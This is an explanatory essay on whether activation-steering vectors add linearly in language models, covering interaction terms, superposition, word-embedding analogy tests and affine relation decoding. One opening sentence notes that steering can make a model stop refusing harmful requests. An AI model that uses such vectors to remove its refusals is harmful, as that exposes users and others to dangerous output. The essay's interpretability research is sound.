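# Whether language model behaviors combine linearly under activation arithmetic

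## What it means to add two behaviors as vectors

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model processes a text, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to its internal state. The model might then give shorter answers, answer in German, or stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers have built such vectors for sentiment, toxicity, honesty, refusal and output language, among other things. People who deploy a model usually want several of these properties at once, and the simplest way to get two of them would be to add both vectors, but it is not obvious that this works. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier evidence on plain addition as mixed: some studies found destructive interference, others found mild success, and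 none isolated the cause.

### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which take text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and first turn each token into a vector. These vectors range from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and they then pass through a stack of layers. The influential paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a series of updates to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer.

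A layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun it refers to. The MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each token separately. Before each block, most models apply layer normalization, which rescales the activation to a standard size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

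Adding two steering vectors looks promising because the residual stream only adds, and the model itself uses it to sum hundreds of vectors on every forward pass. The vectors don't interfere with each other when they are added to the stream, so any interference has to come from how later layers process the sum.

### Making a steering vector

Take conciseness. Kang and colleagues started with 540 prompts and made a second copy of each with a short instruction at the end, such as "Be concise". They ran both versions through a model and recorded the activation at the last token before the answer begins. Then they averaged the activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other:

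$$v = \mu_{\text{concise}} - \mu_{\text{plain}}$$

Each topic appears on both sides, so the topics cancel, and what remains is the average difference that the instruction made. This recipe goes by the name of difference of means. To use the vector, they scaled it to length 1 and added it to the activation $h$ on new prompts that had no instruction about length:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

The steering strength is $\alpha$. If it is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Strengths are also hard to compare across models. Kang and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8 on Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Qwen models because the vectors from the two families differ so much in size. At a suitable strength, one steered Llama model, asked how to be more productive while working from home, answered, "Set boundaries: Work in a quiet space, avoid distractions."

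Steering toward two behaviors at the same layer means adding both vectors, each scaled by its own strength: $h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$.

### The question, stated exactly

Let $g$ be anything one can measure about the model's response, and let $a$ and $b$ be two steering vectors already multiplied by their strengths. The effect of $a$ alone is $g(h+a) - g(h)$. The response is linear if it satisfies scaling, meaning that doubling a vector doubles its effect, and additivity, meaning that the effect of both vectors together equals the sum of their separate effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah defined a linear representation by two matching properties, which he called "Intensity as Scaling" and "Composition as Addition".

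The interaction term measures how far additivity fails:

$$I = g(h+a+b) - g(h+a) - g(h+b) + g(h)$$

The interaction term is zero when additivity holds. If we regroup the formula, the first two terms give the effect of $b$ when $a$ is already present, and the last two subtract the effect of $b$ on its own. So the interaction term measures how much the presence of $a$ changes the effect of $b$.

The effects of two vectors can each scale with the vector's strength and still not add when the vectors are combined. For example, if a response were proportional to the strength of whichever vector was stronger, doubling $a$ or $b$ alone would double its effect, but adding $b$ to an equally strong $a$ would change nothing. Experiments that vary the strength of a single vector therefore cannot show whether the effects of two vectors add.

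Additivity is also different from what a user wants, which is to see both behaviors. Suppose the vector for German, used alone, also makes answers longer. A perfectly additive sum of the German and conciseness vectors will then produce answers less concise than the conciseness vector would alone. If the German vector's effect on length is large enough, the answers won't be concise at all, and the combination will fail even though the interaction term is zero. Conversely, two vectors may weaken each other considerably but leave enough of both effects for a reader to notice. A useful experiment therefore has to measure both behaviors under each vector separately and under the sum.

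### Three levels at which a sum can hold

We have not yet specified what $g$ measures. There are three natural choices, and the same pair of vectors can be additive for one but not for another.

The lowest level is the activations themselves. Additivity is trivially true at the layer where the experimenter adds the vectors, so the useful test is whether it also holds for activations that the model produces by itself. For example, asking for a short answer and asking for an answer in German each shift the activation relative to a plain prompt. Does asking for both shift it by the sum of those two shifts? *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tests this for personas and tasks, using four prompts and the interaction term above with activations in place of $g$.

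The middle level is the model's log-odds, which measure how strongly it favors a particular next token or answer. The log-odds of an outcome are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it occurs to the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50 percent gives log-odds of 0, and 1 percent gives about −4.6. The highest level is behavior in the finished text, such as the answer's length, its language, and whether it complies with the request.

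The remaining layers turn the activations into log-odds, and their nonlinearity hardly matters for a small enough push. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) write the change in the logits as approximately $J_h v$, where $J_h$ is the matrix of slopes of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation $h$. This expression is linear in $v$, so the effects of very small vectors approximately add, just as a smooth curve looks straight up close. However, steering vectors have to be large enough to change behavior, and the slopes depend on $h$. Once $a$ has been added, the effect of $b$ depends on the slopes at $h+a$. For a smooth $g$, the leading part of the interaction term is $a^\top H b$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$. Doubling both vectors roughly doubles their separate effects but quadruples this part.

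Shafran and Geva found that the slopes vary a lot. Across 50 concepts and four models, the direction that best promoted a concept changed substantially with the context, and a direction that promoted its concept in one context could suppress it in another. They changed the context by changing the prompt rather than by adding a first vector, but in both cases $b$ is added to a different $h$.

A failure of additivity in the activations also need not change the model's output much. Xu found that the interaction term could be large in the raw activations while the output stayed close to normal, possibly because normalization removes some of the discrepancy before the next layer uses it.

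The conversion from log-odds to probabilities is also nonlinear, so effects that add exactly in log-odds generally don't add in probability. Suppose each of two vectors adds exactly 3 to the log-odds of some outcome, and both together add exactly 6. If the outcome starts at 1 percent, each vector alone raises it to about 17 percent. Adding the separate gains predicts 33 percent for the pair, but the actual figure is 80 percent. If the outcome starts at 50 percent, each vector alone raises it to about 95 percent. Adding the gains then predicts an impossible 140 percent, and the actual figure is 99.8 percent. In probabilities, the vectors seem to reinforce each other in the first case and interfere with each other in the second, even though the interaction term in log-odds is zero in both.

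With a full vocabulary, each token's probability depends on the logits of all the others, so it can fall even while its own logit rises. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified model whose logits are exactly linear in $\alpha$. Even in this model, the probabilities of most tokens that belong to the target concept rise to a peak and then fall as $\alpha$ grows, because other tokens' logits rise faster. Only the log-odds between two particular tokens stay linear in $\alpha$, because they are the difference of the two logits. Additivity is therefore easier to observe in an experiment that makes a model choose between two fixed answers than in one that tracks a single answer against everything else the model might write.

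A steering vector can also do little to introduce words that the context does not already support. When Shafran and Geva steered models at strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5 percent of the increase in probability went to tokens already ranked in the top 2.5 percent. If almost nothing in the context favors the second behavior, adding its vector at a moderate strength may leave the text unchanged.

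The last step turns probabilities into text, with each chosen token becoming input for the next. An early German word makes later German words more likely, so a small shift can grow over an answer of dozens or hundreds of tokens. If the model always takes the most likely token, a shift that never changes which token ranks first has no visible effect.

An interaction term can reflect the scoring scale as well as the model. Kang and colleagues score conciseness by the fraction of the original length that steering removes, with a floor at zero. If two vectors each cut an answer by 60 percent, the pair would have to cut it by 120 percent to be additive on this scale, which is impossible. Their language score counts an answer as a success only if a classifier gives the target language a probability above 95 percent, so a vector can raise that probability substantially without improving the score.

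### Directions that can be read and directions that can be summed

The reason to expect sums to work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each feature, meaning a property of the input, as having its own direction. When several features are present, the activation is the weighted sum of their directions. If later layers use those directions, adding a steering vector is the same operation the model already uses to combine features.

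Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle centered on zero, the sum of the vectors for Tuesday and Friday points between Wednesday and Thursday. The weak version is hard to refute, because one can always say that a failed case wasn't among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore argue that the claim is testable only for a particular feature in a particular model, at a given layer and on given data. Claims about sums surely have to be that specific too.

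Even where the hypothesis holds, directions can overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks, one of which arranged five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature also registers as slight activity in several others. Networks can tolerate this when few features are active at a time, and nonlinear functions filter out some of the interference. Steering is more disruptive because, as *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points out, a push along one feature's direction also disturbs the features that share it.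 Adding two vectors produces two sets of disturbances.

A separate problem is that finding a concept in the activations is easier than finding a vector that will change it. A probe is a direction used as a detector, and a high dot product with the activation means that the concept is present. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a model forming a representation that a probe can read and the model using that representation to produce its output. A good detector can also be a poor steering vector. Suppose positive sentiment raises the first number in an activation and leaves the second unchanged, while irrelevant noise raises both. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise. Adding that detector to an activation as a steering vector therefore lowers the second number, which sentiment doesn't affect.

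Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this matters in practice by comparing a continuous range of directions, from a noise-corrected detector to the plain difference of means, while holding their side effect on unrelated text fixed. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing. So high probe accuracy is weak evidence that a direction steers well by itself, let alone when added to another.

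Adding two vectors also requires each concept to cause the same shift in activations regardless of which other concepts are present. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) call this additive linearity in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, and it is equivalent to an interaction term of zero in the activations. They tested 46 image models for a looser requirement, that the shift keep the same direction even if its size varies. For the step from two to three, every model had a consistent direction within each kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, but the direction carried over detectably between kinds in only 46.9 percent of the tests. Language models may well differ, since text often names the shared concept outright and pictures don't. But the direction for conciseness may also change when a second vector switches the answer from English to German, in which case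 a conciseness vector averaged over English prompts would no longer match it.

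## King minus man plus woman: analogies in word embeddings

Researchers tried the same arithmetic on single words years before anyone steered a language model. A word embedding gives each word the same vector in every sentence. If you take the vector for "king", subtract the one for "man" and add the one for "woman", the nearest word other than those three is "queen". *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017) recounts that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported this pattern in 2013 for vectors from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model.

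The example is a test of additivity. Treat "man" as the plain case. "King" adds royalty, "woman" adds femaleness, and "queen" adds both. The interaction term is then

$$v_{\text{queen}} - v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{woman}} + v_{\text{man}}$$

If the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals the vector for "queen", the four words form a parallelogram. This should be easy to observe in word embeddings, since no layers or normalization come between the sum and the measurement.

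### How the test works

The best-known embeddings come from word2vec, a program that learns from which words occur near each other. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) describes its most common form. The program moves through a large text one word at a time and learns two vectors for every word, one for its use as a target and one for its use as context for other words. Training raises the dot product between a target and the words around it, and lowers it for words drawn at random. Users normally keep the target vectors, which have a few hundred numbers each, and discard the context vectors. GloVe, a rival method, fits similar dot products to tables of word counts. Neither method trains on analogies, so the parallelograms surprised people.

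An analogy question has the form "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?" The standard rule for answering it, 3CosAdd, adds the offset $a^* - a$ to $b$ and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result:

$$\arg\max_x \cos(x,\; b - a + a^*)$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

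Suppose each word's vector has three numbers, with man = (1, −1, 0), woman = (1, 1, 0), king = (4, −1, 0), queen = (4, 1, 0) and apple = (0, 0, 3). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 2, 0), and adding it to "king" gives (4, 1, 0). The result has a cosine of 1 with "queen", 0.88 with "king", and 0 with "apple", so the rule returns "queen".

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced models designed to preserve these regularities and a test set to measure them, with 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies, plurals and comparatives. Word2vec vectors trained on Google News answer 74 percent of the questions correctly under the standard rule, even though the answer could be almost any word in the vocabulary. Accuracy varies a lot by category. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh,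 Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) reports 95.4 percent for the capitals of well-known countries and 9.2 percent for currencies, using vectors trained on Wikipedia. Plain sums sometimes worked too. Allen cites "Czech" plus "currency", which lands near "koruna".

### The excluded answers

Popular accounts of the result often omit that the standard rule excludes $a$, $a^*$ and $b$ as answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction and found that the nearest word to $b - a + a^*$ was $b$ itself ("king" in king minus man plus woman) in 93 percent of cases and $a^*$ ("woman") in another 5 percent.

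A small change to the toy example shows how this happens. Let woman = (1, −0.5, 2), so that the offset from "man" is (0, 0.5, 2). This offset is about as long as before, but it points mostly in a different direction from the offset between "king" and "queen". The sum is now (4, −0.5, 2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with "king" and 0.84 with "queen". If the code excludes "king", the answer is still "queen", and the test counts this as a success even though adding the offset lowered the cosine with "queen" from 0.88 to 0.84.

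Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that the Google News vectors' accuracy on the full test set fell from 74 to 21 percent when the code could return the input words. They also reexamined analogies that people had cited as evidence of gender bias. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the standard code returns "gynecologist", and for the version with "he" and "she" it returns "nurse". When the input words are allowed, both answers are "doctor". Nissim and colleagues don't deny that embeddings contain human biases, but the standard code could not have given the unbiased answer here, because it excludes "doctor" as an input word.

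When the input words are excluded as possible answers, the right answer may win only because it was already $b$'s nearest neighbor. One could defend the exclusion because a person solving an analogy wouldn't repeat a word from the question either, but Linzen replies that a person's common sense is irrelevant if the test is supposed to measure geometry.

Linzen tested this with baselines that ignore some or all of the offset. In one set of word2vec vectors, 3CosAdd averaged 60 percent accuracy across categories. Returning the nearest neighbor of $b$ scored about 24 percent, and returning the word nearest to $b + a^*$, which leaves out the subtraction, scored about 31 percent. For plurals, the nearest neighbor alone was right 70 percent of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave 45 percent. This is because "bananas" is so close to "banana" that adding almost any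 modest offset to "banana" gives the right answer.

3CosAdd still beat these baselines in every category, which is decent evidence that the offset contributes something, but it is hard to tell how much from accuracy alone. Linzen compared three sets of vectors that differed in how many neighboring words the program considered. The set with the lowest accuracy, 53 percent, had the largest lead over the nearest-neighbor baseline, 42 points, so it gave the strongest evidence for consistent offsets.

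He also reversed the questions. If the offset from "debug" to "debugging" is consistent, subtracting it from "screaming" should give "scream" as reliably as adding it to "scream" gives "screaming". Accuracy instead fell by 11 points on average, with larger drops for common capitals (from 90 to 53 percent) and for US cities and their states (from 69 to 17 percent). Categories with larger drops also tended to have larger drops in the nearest-neighbor baseline, with a correlation of 0.72. The city questions have a further problem, because a state has many cities, and if they all had the same offset to "Illinois", they would all have the same vector.

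### How parallel the offsets are

A bad test doesn't show that the regularity is absent. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separated the two questions by splitting the analogy score into its parts. Write $o_a = a^* - a$ for the offset taken from the first pair and $o_b = b^* - b$ for the offset that would be exactly right. Apart from a division by the vectors' lengths, the score of the correct answer is

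$$(b + o_a)\cdot b^* = b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b$$

The first term measures how similar $b$ and $b^*$ already are. Only the second measures whether the two offsets agree, and the third doesn't involve the correct answer. On a benchmark of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, the first term was large and the second was almost always smaller.

The same algebra gives the condition for $b^*$ to beat $b$ when both are allowed. For vectors of length 1, $o_a \cdot o_b$ has to exceed $1 - \cos(b, b^*)$. That quantity is half the squared length of $o_b$, so if the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them must be under 60 degrees, which means a cosine above 0.5. Fournier and colleagues found that the offsets do have similar lengths, but their cosines are well short of 0.5:

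| Type of relation | Mean cosine between offsets | Mean cosine, mismatched categories | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (singular to plural) | 0.295 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (adding "un-" or "-less") | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic (country to capital) | 0.198 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic (synonyms, antonyms) | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

The second column of numbers comes from a control in which Fournier and colleagues built nonsense relations by pairing words from unrelated categories. The offsets for these pairs were still somewhat parallel. This happens because countries sit in one region of the space and capitals in another, so any offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, even for a mismatched pair such as France and Beijing. For encyclopedic relations, the nonsense offsets were more parallel than the real ones.

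The last column corrects for this. It gives the probability that the cosine between two correctly paired offsets exceeds the cosine between two offsets from the same relation with shuffled partners, so 0.5 is chance. Inflections score far above chance, and capitals and other encyclopedic relations only slightly above it. Word vectors therefore contain offsets that are strongly regular for grammar and weakly regular for facts. 3CosAdd measures this regularity poorly. For example, the Numberbatch embedding had the highest pairing consistency for inflections (0.924) but answered only 36 percent of the inflection questions, against 69 percent for word2vec.

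Much of the trouble comes from taking the offset from a single pair. Allen reports work by Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka in which the average offset over many pairs did better than any one pair's offset, probably because the peculiarities of individual words cancel. Fournier and colleagues give a formula for the improvement. If $N$ offsets have an average cosine $c$ with each other, their average cosine with the mean direction is

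$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,c}$$

With 50 word pairs, a typical cosine of 0.295 between two offsets corresponds to a cosine of about 0.56 between an offset and the mean of all 50. Some of that increase is an artifact of including each offset in the mean, since even 50 mutually perpendicular offsets would each have a cosine of 0.14 with their mean.

Difference-of-means steering vectors are also average offsets, which is encouraging for steering. However, an average offset equals the mean of the end words' vectors minus the mean of the start words' vectors, so it contains no information about how the words are paired. It can point from countries toward capitals, but the choice of Paris over Beijing has to come from the vector for France. Steering needs roughly the same arrangement, in which the steering vector makes the output German and the prompt determines the topic.

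Some methods solve analogies without using the offset. One is LRCos, which *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) names as the best performer of its time. LRCos trains a classifier to recognize the target class, such as capitals, then multiplies the classifier's score for each word by that word's cosine with $b$. A relation can be easy to recover from the vectors even when it doesn't correspond to adding an offset.

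### When theory predicts a parallelogram

Most explanations of why the arithmetic works at all begin with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x, c) = \log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's training objective is at its optimum when the dot product of the vector for $x$ with the context vector for $c$ equals $\text{PMI}(x,c)$ minus a constant. The constant cancels when we subtract two words, which leaves

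$$(v_x - v_y)\cdot u_c = \log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c\mid y)}$$

where $u_c$ is the context vector. An offset is thus a list of log ratios, one for every word in the vocabulary. Two offsets are equal when all their ratios match. If "her" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", it must also be eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", and the same must hold for every other word. It obviously fails for "bee", which turns up near "queen" for reasons that have nothing to do with women.

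Ethayarajh and colleagues proved this equivalence under idealized conditions, along with a second one that is easier to check. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI, of two words as $\text{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y)$, and show that the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises, so pairs with equal csPMI are equally far apart. They prove that an analogy holds exactly over a set of word pairs when all pairs have the same csPMI, the first words of any two pairs have the same csPMI as the second words, and the vectors for those four words lie in one plane. The four vectors then form a four-sided figure with equal opposite sides, which is a parallelogram unless two of the sides cross.

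A revised version of the paper spells out the strong assumptions the proof needs. The vectors must reproduce the co-occurrence statistics without error and span the whole space. Every word must be equally likely to appear in its own context. The context vectors must be a scaled copy of the word vectors. None of these holds exactly, and a few hundred dimensions can't reproduce a table covering a whole vocabulary. The prediction still does fairly well. Across the 14 categories of the original test, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. Common capitals had the smallest variance and the highest accuracy, while currencies had the largest variance and the lowest accuracy. Rarity may partly explain the result for currencies, since a country and its currency occur together a median of only 19 times in Wikipedia, and rare pairs have noisier vectors.

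Under the same assumptions, rare words have longer vectors than common ones, so the sum of two word vectors points more toward the rarer word. For example, "the" plus "apple" stays close to "apple". Similarly, adding two steering vectors of unequal length without rescaling them would give a sum that points more toward the longer one.

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, instead wrote down exactly what separates the sum from the right answer:

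$$v_{\text{queen}} = v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}} + C^{\dagger}(\rho + \Delta\sigma - \Delta\tau\,\mathbf{1})$$

Here $C^{\dagger}$ is a linear map from co-occurrence statistics to embeddings, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The paraphrase error $\rho$ is small if the words that appear around "king" and "woman" together also appear around "queen" and "man" together. The terms $\Delta\sigma$ and $\Delta\tau$ compare how strongly the two words in each pair depend on each other statistically, with $\Delta\sigma$ for dependence given each context word and $\Delta\tau$ for dependence overall. The derivation assumes that the context vectors span the space, that compressing the statistics into a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves sums, and that all the relevant words sometimes occur together.

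Under this theory, plain sums must meet a stricter condition than analogies. For "man" plus "royal" to give "king", the two words must be nearly independent. An analogy doesn't require this, because the dependence within one pair of words can offset the dependence within the other.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured these error terms in a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia. Only 16 percent of the required word pairs, such as "king" and "woman", occurred within the same five-word window, although vectors trained with that window solved analogies about as well as expected. Where the errors could be computed, they were large. In every category, the supposed paraphrase ranked on average below the 700,000th closest of 100 million possible word pairs. The dependence errors, even after any cancellation, were three to nine times as large as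 the paraphrase error. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a corpus and context window big enough to avoid missing counts, so the small sample partly defends their explanation against these results. But the vectors were trained on the same sample and solved analogies without those counts. The equation may well be correct as algebra, but its central condition, a small paraphrase error, does little to explain why the analogies work.

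According to Allen, who proposed a competing theory, two earlier theories need stronger conditions. Arora and colleagues (2016) modeled a text as a random walk through the embedding space, in which each word appears with a log probability proportional to its dot product with the current position. Analogies are linear in this model if word vectors point evenly in all directions, their lengths stay below a fixed bound, and each word has a single vector. But word2vec learns two vectors per word, and Mimno and Thompson found that its word vectors point in roughly the same direction. Gittens and colleagues (2017) showed that adding word vectors gives the vector of a paraphrase if context words are independent given the target and all words are equally frequent, but real word frequencies are extremely uneven.

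All of these theories rely on a model whose predictions come directly from dot products of word vectors. A transformer has that form only at the final matrix that produces the logits, so the theories give no guarantee for a vector added at a middle layer.

### Controls for activation arithmetic

The history of 3CosAdd suggests four controls, which apply equally to analogy tests inside language models and to sums of steering vectors.

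- Run a baseline without the offset. Linzen's nearest-neighbor rule solved 70 percent of plurals this way. For a sum of two steering vectors, the matching baseline is each vector alone.
- Exclude no answers. If the combined vector leaves the output unchanged or produces just one of the two behaviors, the experiment has to count that as a failure. Scoring only a shortlist of expected answers brings back the problem that Nissim and colleagues found.
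- Reverse the offset. Subtracting a vector should not produce the behavior that adding it produces. If it does, as with 45 percent of plurals, the starting point was doing the work. Equal effects in both directions are too much to demand, given how far accuracy fell on the reversed questions.
- Add a random vector of the same length. This shows what any push of that size would do. Fournier and colleagues' mismatched categories suggest a stricter version, a vector built by the same recipe from unrelated groups of examples, because such vectors can share a direction for reasons unrelated to the behavior.

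## Analogy arithmetic inside language models

A word embedding has a single vector for "Poland", whereas a language model produces a different activation for it at every layer and in every sentence, so there are several ways to define the offset from a country to its capital. It could be the difference between the activations for "Warsaw" and "Poland" at the same layer, which is closest to the arithmetic on word embeddings. It could also be the difference between a middle-layer activation for "Poland" and the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "Warsaw", or a vector that the model itself adds while answering a question. Researchers have tried all three, and the results depend heavily on the relation.

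### An MLP output that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for vectors that a model adds by itself. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, tiny by current standards. They gave it one solved example and asked for the capital of Poland. To see which token the model would pick if it stopped at each layer, they applied its final matrix to the activation after that layer. Just before layer 19, the top token was "Poland". After the MLP block in layer 19 added its output to the residual stream, the top token was "Warsaw".

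They then tested that one MLP output on unrelated text. Each new prompt repeated three random words and a country, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The natural continuation is "China", and nothing in the text hints at capitals. While the model processed this prompt, they replaced the MLP outputs in the last few layers (18 to 23) with the vector from the question about Poland. The model answered "Beijing", whereas it should have answered "Warsaw" if the vector had simply encoded that word.

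They repeated this with a vector that capitalizes a word's first letter and one that puts verbs in the past tense.

| Task | Correct answer became the top token | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| "brown" to "Brown" | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The correct answer often rose in the ranking without reaching first place. On average, capitals rose from about tenth to third, and the past tenses of regular verbs rose from about seventh to third.

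These percentages are low compared with the scores for word embeddings, but the test is stricter. Any token in the vocabulary can be the top prediction, including the country itself, which usually stayed there when the vector had no effect. The baseline is the unmodified model, without the offset. This comparison doesn't rule out that overwriting several MLP outputs with any vector would disturb the prediction, but disturbance alone wouldn't produce capital cities with one vector and capital letters with another. In a separate task about colored objects, GPT-2 Medium scored 41 percent when intact, 4.5 percent without the top third of its MLP blocks, and 29.5 percent with the capitalization vector in their place. The vector's sign matters, since subtracting it gave 0 percent.

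It is less clear that the vector computes the function "take the capital of". It may only push the model toward capital cities in general, while the activation for the country determines which city, much as with a mean offset between word embeddings. In one of its errors, the modified model answered "Vienna" for Armenia, which fits this reading.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the capitalization vector worked well, but the other two had weak effects. In GPT-2 Medium, Merullo and colleagues tested six more relations for the switch from the question's subject to its answer. They found it for "able" to "unable", but not for a person's nationality, a country's language or an animal's kind, where several subjects share an answer. Plurals mostly lacked it too, even though each noun has only one plural, so a one-to-one relation isn't enough to produce the switch. The switch also disappeared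 when the prompt already contained the answer, which the model can copy.

### Relations as affine maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one simple formula could replace everything the model does between reading a subject and producing the answer. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the activation at "Davis" in a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute $o = F(s)$, where $F$ is nonlinear. Around one particular subject $s_0$, a tangent approximates $F$:

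$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0) = Ws + b$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of slopes of each coordinate of $o$ with respect to each coordinate of $s$, and $b$ is the vector of constant terms. A formula that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector is called an affine map. Hernandez and colleagues averaged $W$ and $b$ over eight subjects and applied the resulting map to new subjects.

Adding a fixed offset is the special case in which $W$ is the identity matrix. In general, the step from subject to answer is

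$$o - s = (W - I)s + b$$

which varies with the subject. A relation can therefore be perfectly affine and still have no fixed offset.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, using only facts the model got right. They measured faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own. In 48 percent of the relations, the map reproduced the model's answer for a majority of subjects. Faithfulness was about 93 percent for superlatives and 84 to 87 percent for capitals, depending on the prompt's wording. For people's occupations, it was 41 to 46 percent. No method they tried scored above 6 percent for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J could name 69 of them.

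The tangent was too flat, so they multiplied $W$ by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. Setting the constant to zero provides a baseline, because the map then ignores the subject and gives the same answer every time. That answer matched the model's answer 17 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent when the constant was 2.25.

A pure offset, $s$ plus the mean of $o - s$, did worse than the affine map in every category of relation. This isn't quite a fair test of analogy arithmetic, because $s$ and $o$ come from different layers. The two layers may well represent the same information differently, and a fixed offset can't correct for that even if the relation is regular.

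In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) split the affine map into its matrix and its added vector and tested each on word pairs. In GPT-J, for 14 relations of word form, such as plurals, the full map was 95 percent faithful and the matrix alone 90 percent. For other relations, the full map was 61 percent faithful and the matrix alone 40 percent. The added vector alone could not reproduce word forms, but it did well on relations of fact and meaning. In Llama-7b, for example, it scored 45 percent on the colors of objects, compared with 19 percent for the matrix alone.

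Word embeddings show the opposite pattern, with regular offsets for inflection and weak ones for facts. A plausible explanation is that producing "dogs" from "dog" requires carrying the noun's identity from the middle layer to the output, which takes a matrix. Few colors are common, so adding a constant vector that favors color words could already produce many correct answers. The scoring may also overstate the matrix's accuracy because it considers only the first token, so a bare stem can count as correct when the model splits the longer word into several tokens. For nouns ending in "-ness", the matrix's top prediction was the stem in 35 of 48 cases, though for plurals it was the full form in all 42.

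An affine map that matches the model's answers might still not describe what the model uses. To check, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map to find the change in $s$ that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar":

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $o'$ is the activation that yields "guitar" and $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. Adding $\Delta s$ to the activation for Miles Davis made the model continue with "guitar". For capitals, such edits succeeded 92 to 94 percent of the time. This shows that adding a vector can change one fact into another, but the vector is specific to that exchange of answers.

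### Why some relations are more linear than others

The frequency of the facts in the training text explains part of the difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and answers occurred together in the public training data of the OLMo models. These counts correlated at 0.82 with the success rate of edits like the one above. The average success rate exceeded 90 percent once the subjects and answers of a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, the stage of training at which a relation reached the threshold made no difference.

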